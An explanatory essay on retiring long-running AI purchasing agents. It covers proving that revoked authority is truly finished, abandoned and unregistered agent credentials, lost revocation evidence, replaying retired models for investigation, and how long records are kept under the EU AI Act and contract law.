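*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a paper from September 2026, shows by counterexample that ordinary signs of shutdown are not enough to establish that an agent's work has stopped. The example applies to Ash and Birch, the two firms that share a sub-agent for buying paper. Ash's task has put a message in a queue and reserved some paper at a supplier when Ash decides to stop it. Ash receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the token that started it, and sees that its own program has exited. All three signs are accurate, but the queue had already accepted the message,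 so the sub-agent can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a purchase.

If the sub-agent kept running unchanged, it might go on using Ash's authority alongside Birch's. Deleting it would prevent this, but would also stop Birch's legitimate orders.

Each sign of shutdown leaves something open:

| Sign | What it shows | What may still be active |
|---|---|---|
| A service confirms a cancellation | The service accepted or attempted the request | Sub-agents' work, prepared payments, messages already passed on |
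| The program exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, tokens, scheduled jobs, queues |
| The issuer revokes a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, stored approvals, work already accepted |
| One service reports nothing outstanding | That service has closed its own list | Messages on their way to or from other services |

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that actions could take effect after someone had cancelled the run.

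### Proving that a grant is finished

The September paper proposes a protocol for establishing *quiescence*, which means that a particular grant can no longer cause any new action at a listed set of services. If Ash withdrew, the protocol would work roughly as follows:

1. A ledger permanently marks Ash's grant as retired, so nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent.
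2. Each service that can carry out an action installs a *fence*. From then on, it refuses anything that relies on Ash's grant.
3. Each service issues a receipt for every relevant action it accepted before its fence went up.
4. The services account for every message on the list by recording whether the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. Work that Birch has independently authorised can continue, but only after the system explicitly moves it to Birch's grant. The move can't change what the work is.
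6. A verifier combines the services' signed reports and gives a verdict.

The fourth step is necessary because, while an order was travelling between the bank and the paper supplier, each could truthfully report that nothing was outstanding.

The verifier can return three verdicts. *Quiescent* means every check succeeded. *Not quiescent* means the verifier found something still open, such as the reservation. *Indeterminate* means it found nothing open but lacks some of the evidence, perhaps because the supplier never replied. A missing reply doesn't prove that the grant is finished, however long the verifier waits.

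Even a verdict of quiescent doesn't show that all work has stopped, because Birch's orders may continue. It also doesn't reverse payments the bank accepted before its fence took effect. Someone still has to settle those payments, and any refund needs its own authorisation.

The paper proves that the verifier never wrongly declares a grant quiescent, but only under demanding assumptions. The list of services must include every one through which the old authority could act. Each service must enforce its fence and report everything it accepted earlier, and the ledger must survive crashes without losing entries. If a service offers no way to check or block an action, and the authority there has no reliable expiry date, the verdict stays indeterminate. No method could settle the question in that case, because the service would look the same from outside whether or not a late purchase was pending.

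The test of the protocol covered only 17 cases, which ran locally with simulated actions and no outside services. The late action went through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that retired the grant without a fence. In both cases with a fence, the system refused the action and still refused it after a restart. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had altered to be misleading. This is good evidence that the fence is what stops a late action, but not that real banks and suppliers would build fences or issue the receipts.

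A firm that buys office supplies can do something similar by hand. It can ask the bank to refuse the agent's key and list the payments it had already accepted. It can also ask each supplier to list open orders, and wait for any remaining reservations to expire. If a supplier doesn't answer, the firm should record that supplier's open orders as unknown.

### Credentials nobody owns any more

An operator can withdraw only the credentials it knows about. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency reported that an intruder had entered a state government's network through a former administrator's account. The intruder probably found a second administrator's password on a server that the first account could access. In January 2023, the US Interior Department's inspector general reported that the department had been slow to disable unused accounts and had not enforced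 limits on password age, which left more than 6,000 active accounts vulnerable.

The stolen Microsoft key was also a leftover, since it still worked more than two years after Microsoft had planned to retire it.

None of these cases involved an AI agent, and most published figures on abandoned agent credentials come from companies that sell tools for finding them. But there is reason to expect the problem to be worse with agents. When an employee leaves, the employer has to stop paying them, which usually prompts someone to close their accounts. When a team loses interest in an agent, no similar event prompts anyone to revoke its credentials.

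Some organisations also don't know which agents they have. Surapani and colleagues use the term *shadow agent* for an unregistered assistant or script that can use tools. It may run on an employee's own permissions or on a key stored on a laptop, and the service it calls may receive only a generic key. They recommend an inventory that lists each agent's tools and data sources, the sub-agents it can create and the principal accountable for it. They warn that burdensome registration drives people to create agents in secret.

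Giving every agent credential an owner and an end date from the start would help. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the operator should suspend the agent before retiring it, because a credential that looks abandoned may belong to a job that runs once a year.

### Evidence that disappears

An operator that keeps its own records may still lose evidence that others hold. In *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2021) studied what happens to a revoked web certificate's status after it expires. They followed more than a million revoked certificates with expiry dates around March 2020, and normally checked each one's status every 12 hours for 100 days.

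Every Let's Encrypt certificate stopped showing as revoked within three days of expiring. Among the other authorities' certificates, only about 11% showed as revoked for the whole period. In most cases the authority's server stopped returning a definite status, but 589 certificates from 13 authorities changed from "revoked" to "good". One of these belonged to JPMorgan Chase and later changed back.

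The industry's rules required certificate authorities to keep a certificate's status only until the certificate expired. Browsers don't need the status after that because they reject expired certificates, but an investigator who asks in June whether an agent's expired certificate was valid on a day in March might get no answer or, in rare cases, a false one. Certificates that last only six days would make this problem worse. The operator should save a signed copy of the final status before the certificate expires.

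Sub-agents can leave even less behind. As Surapani and colleagues note, they may exist only briefly, while the effects of their actions last. Suppose a sub-agent ran for four minutes on 12 March and approved a false supplier. By that evening, its program, memory and token could be gone, while the supplier remained on the approved list. By April, nobody could write a useful retirement record for it. When a sub-agent starts, the system therefore has to record who authorised it, which tools it has and what limits apply, then add the result when it finishes.

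### Running a retired model again

An investigator who wants to know why the purchasing agent paid a false supplier might try replaying the model on the recorded input. How much this proves depends on how consistently the model answers, which varied 5.8-fold among the nine models from seven providers that Zhou tested in 15,120 comparisons. (The paper's numbers don't quite add up. Running 100 prompts ten times on nine models would take 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400.)

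If Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent of the nine models, gives a very different answer on replay, there is good reason to suspect that another model produced the original or that someone altered the record. A different answer from Kimi K2.5, the least consistent, is expected and proves very little. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared model could have produced the answer. It doesn't show why the model accepted a forged invoice, although an investigator could change parts of the invoice to see which affect the result.

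Many replays together are more informative. Suppose an operator suspects that its provider has substituted another model, and checks *n* randomly chosen answers by replay. If all of them pass, Zhou calculates with 99% confidence that the substitute would fail the check on at most this share of similar prompts:

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

This comes to about 9% after 50 checks and 2.3% after 200. An operator can use such checks to monitor a provider while the agent is working, but they can't settle a dispute about one payment, since that payment may be among the 9%.

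Replay also requires that the model still be available. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, one of the nine models in Zhou's study, on 15 June 2026, about three months after the paper appeared. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to retired models fail. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and it announced this date on 14 April. If the purchasing agent had used Sonnet 4 that spring, an investigator who started when the supplier complained on 20 April would have had eight weeks to run tests. Some cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates, so the investigator might still have found the model at one of them after that.

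Newer models can be hard to replay even while they are available. Zhou set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero. Anthropic's newer models don't accept that setting, and the latest version of its programming interface no longer has it. An operator that plans to rely on replay should run the tests soon after a disputed action and treat the results as support for its other records.

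### What developers promise to preserve

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and keep the answers with a report on the model's use. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that month, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs.

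Because Anthropic keeps the weights, it could run a retired model again, perhaps if a court ordered it to. But its commitment to keep them gives outsiders no right to use the model. Anthropic says that storing weights is cheap, while the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of Anthropic's app can still use the model, and others can request access through the programming interface. The company has not promised to do the same for every model.

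The interviews would be of little use to the supplier, who needs to know what one agent did on 18 March. They cover a model's development and its preferences about future models. The weights alone wouldn't be enough either, because the agent's behaviour also depended on its instructions, tools and memory, which the operator had to preserve.

An operator that customises an OpenAI model could also lose access to the version it paid to train, because OpenAI shuts down customised versions on the same schedule as the models they are based on. An operator can avoid this by using a model whose weights are public and keeping its own copy.

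### How long to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, and the organisations that use them, to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These duties won't apply until the postponed high-risk rules take effect, and they would not cover the purchasing agent. The Act doesn't require anyone to keep an old model in working order.

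These periods don't fit well with the time people have to make claims:

| What the period covers | Length |
|---|---|
| "Revoked" status of an expired Let's Encrypt certificate, measured in 2020 | Up to 3 days |
| Notice before Anthropic retires a public model | At least 60 days |
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | At least 6 months |
| Most contract claims in New York or England | 6 years |
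| Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 10 years from launch |
| Claims for a defective product in the EU | 10 years from launch, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear |

An operator could delete its logs after seven months, still comply with the AI Act's minimum, and have no logs to produce if a customer sues in the second year. The documentation would still exist, but it describes how a system works, not what it did on a particular day. The ten-year period for keeping documentation also starts at launch, so a company that retires a system after nine years has to keep its documentation for only one more year.

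The Act requires each member state to set rules for keeping the documentation available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are up. It has no similar rule for logs, which are often more useful in a dispute. Claims against a dissolved company have their own deadlines, and if the evidence disappears before then, the remaining time is of little use.

Keeping all of a retired agent's records creates privacy and legal risks, even though storage is cheap and nobody knows in advance which entry will matter. The agent's memory and conversations can contain a great deal about people who have nothing to do with any dispute, and a thief can steal whatever the operator keeps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. People can ask for their data to be deleted, although the operator may keep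 what it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. The chance that someone might sue one day is a weak basis for using that exception to keep every conversation.

Keeping different records for different periods makes more sense. The entries in Zhou's log take up about 250 bytes each because they contain hashes instead of messages. A million entries would take up about 250 megabytes, so an operator could easily keep them for ten years. Hashes linked to a person can still count as personal data, so the entries should use codes instead of names. The operator should keep the messages for a shorter period, based on the claims that are likely to arise. After deleting them, the operator can still use the hashes to check whether another party's copy is genuine.

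The operator should stop deleting an agent's records as soon as it has reason to expect a dispute. In the purchasing-agent example, that point came on 25 March, when the operator discovered the copied key. Nobody knew about the fraud yet, but a stolen payment key made a claim fairly likely. Under US law, a company that destroys evidence after it should have foreseen a lawsuit can face penalties in court. The operator should therefore have copied the agent's memory and logs before shutting it down on 31 March.

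### The purchasing agent's retirement record

A retirement record for the purchasing agent could be only a few pages long:

| Entry | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Decision | Who retired the agent on 31 March, and why |
| State | The model versions before and after 10 March, the instructions and tools, and copies of the memory |
| Authority | Every key, token and grant, including those of the sub-agents, with the time each stopped working and who confirmed it |
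| Unfinished work | Every open order, reservation and scheduled job, marked as completed, cancelled, handed over or unknown |
| Known problems | The key copied before 25 March, and the fact that nobody knows when this happened |
| Notices | When the operator informed the bank and each supplier |
| Evidence | Where the logs and saved certificate statuses are, who can open them, and when they may be deleted |
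| Responsibility | The company that answers for the agent, how to reach it, its insurer, and who takes over if it closes |

The investigator would have learned about the copied key and the new model from the record on the first day, though it could not have mentioned the fraud, which nobody discovered until 20 April. The list of notices also matters, because a supplier that nobody has told about the retirement might reasonably keep treating orders in the agent's name as the firm's.

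The entry on responsibility should name a company and a contact there, because individual employees leave. After a share sale, the operator can name itself. After an asset sale, the record should name both the seller, which owes any earlier debts, and the buyer, which probably has the logs. The record should also name the firm, since suppliers may have claims against it whatever happens to the operator.

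The operator shouldn't have the only copy of the record. It could give the firm a copy and register a hash of the record in a transparency log. The firm could also use the contract to require the operator to update the record before any later sale or closure.

A sub-agent that ran for four minutes would need only one line in the purchasing agent's record, not a document like this. The line would give the sub-agent's identifier, the task and authority it received, the result it returned, and the time its token stopped working.
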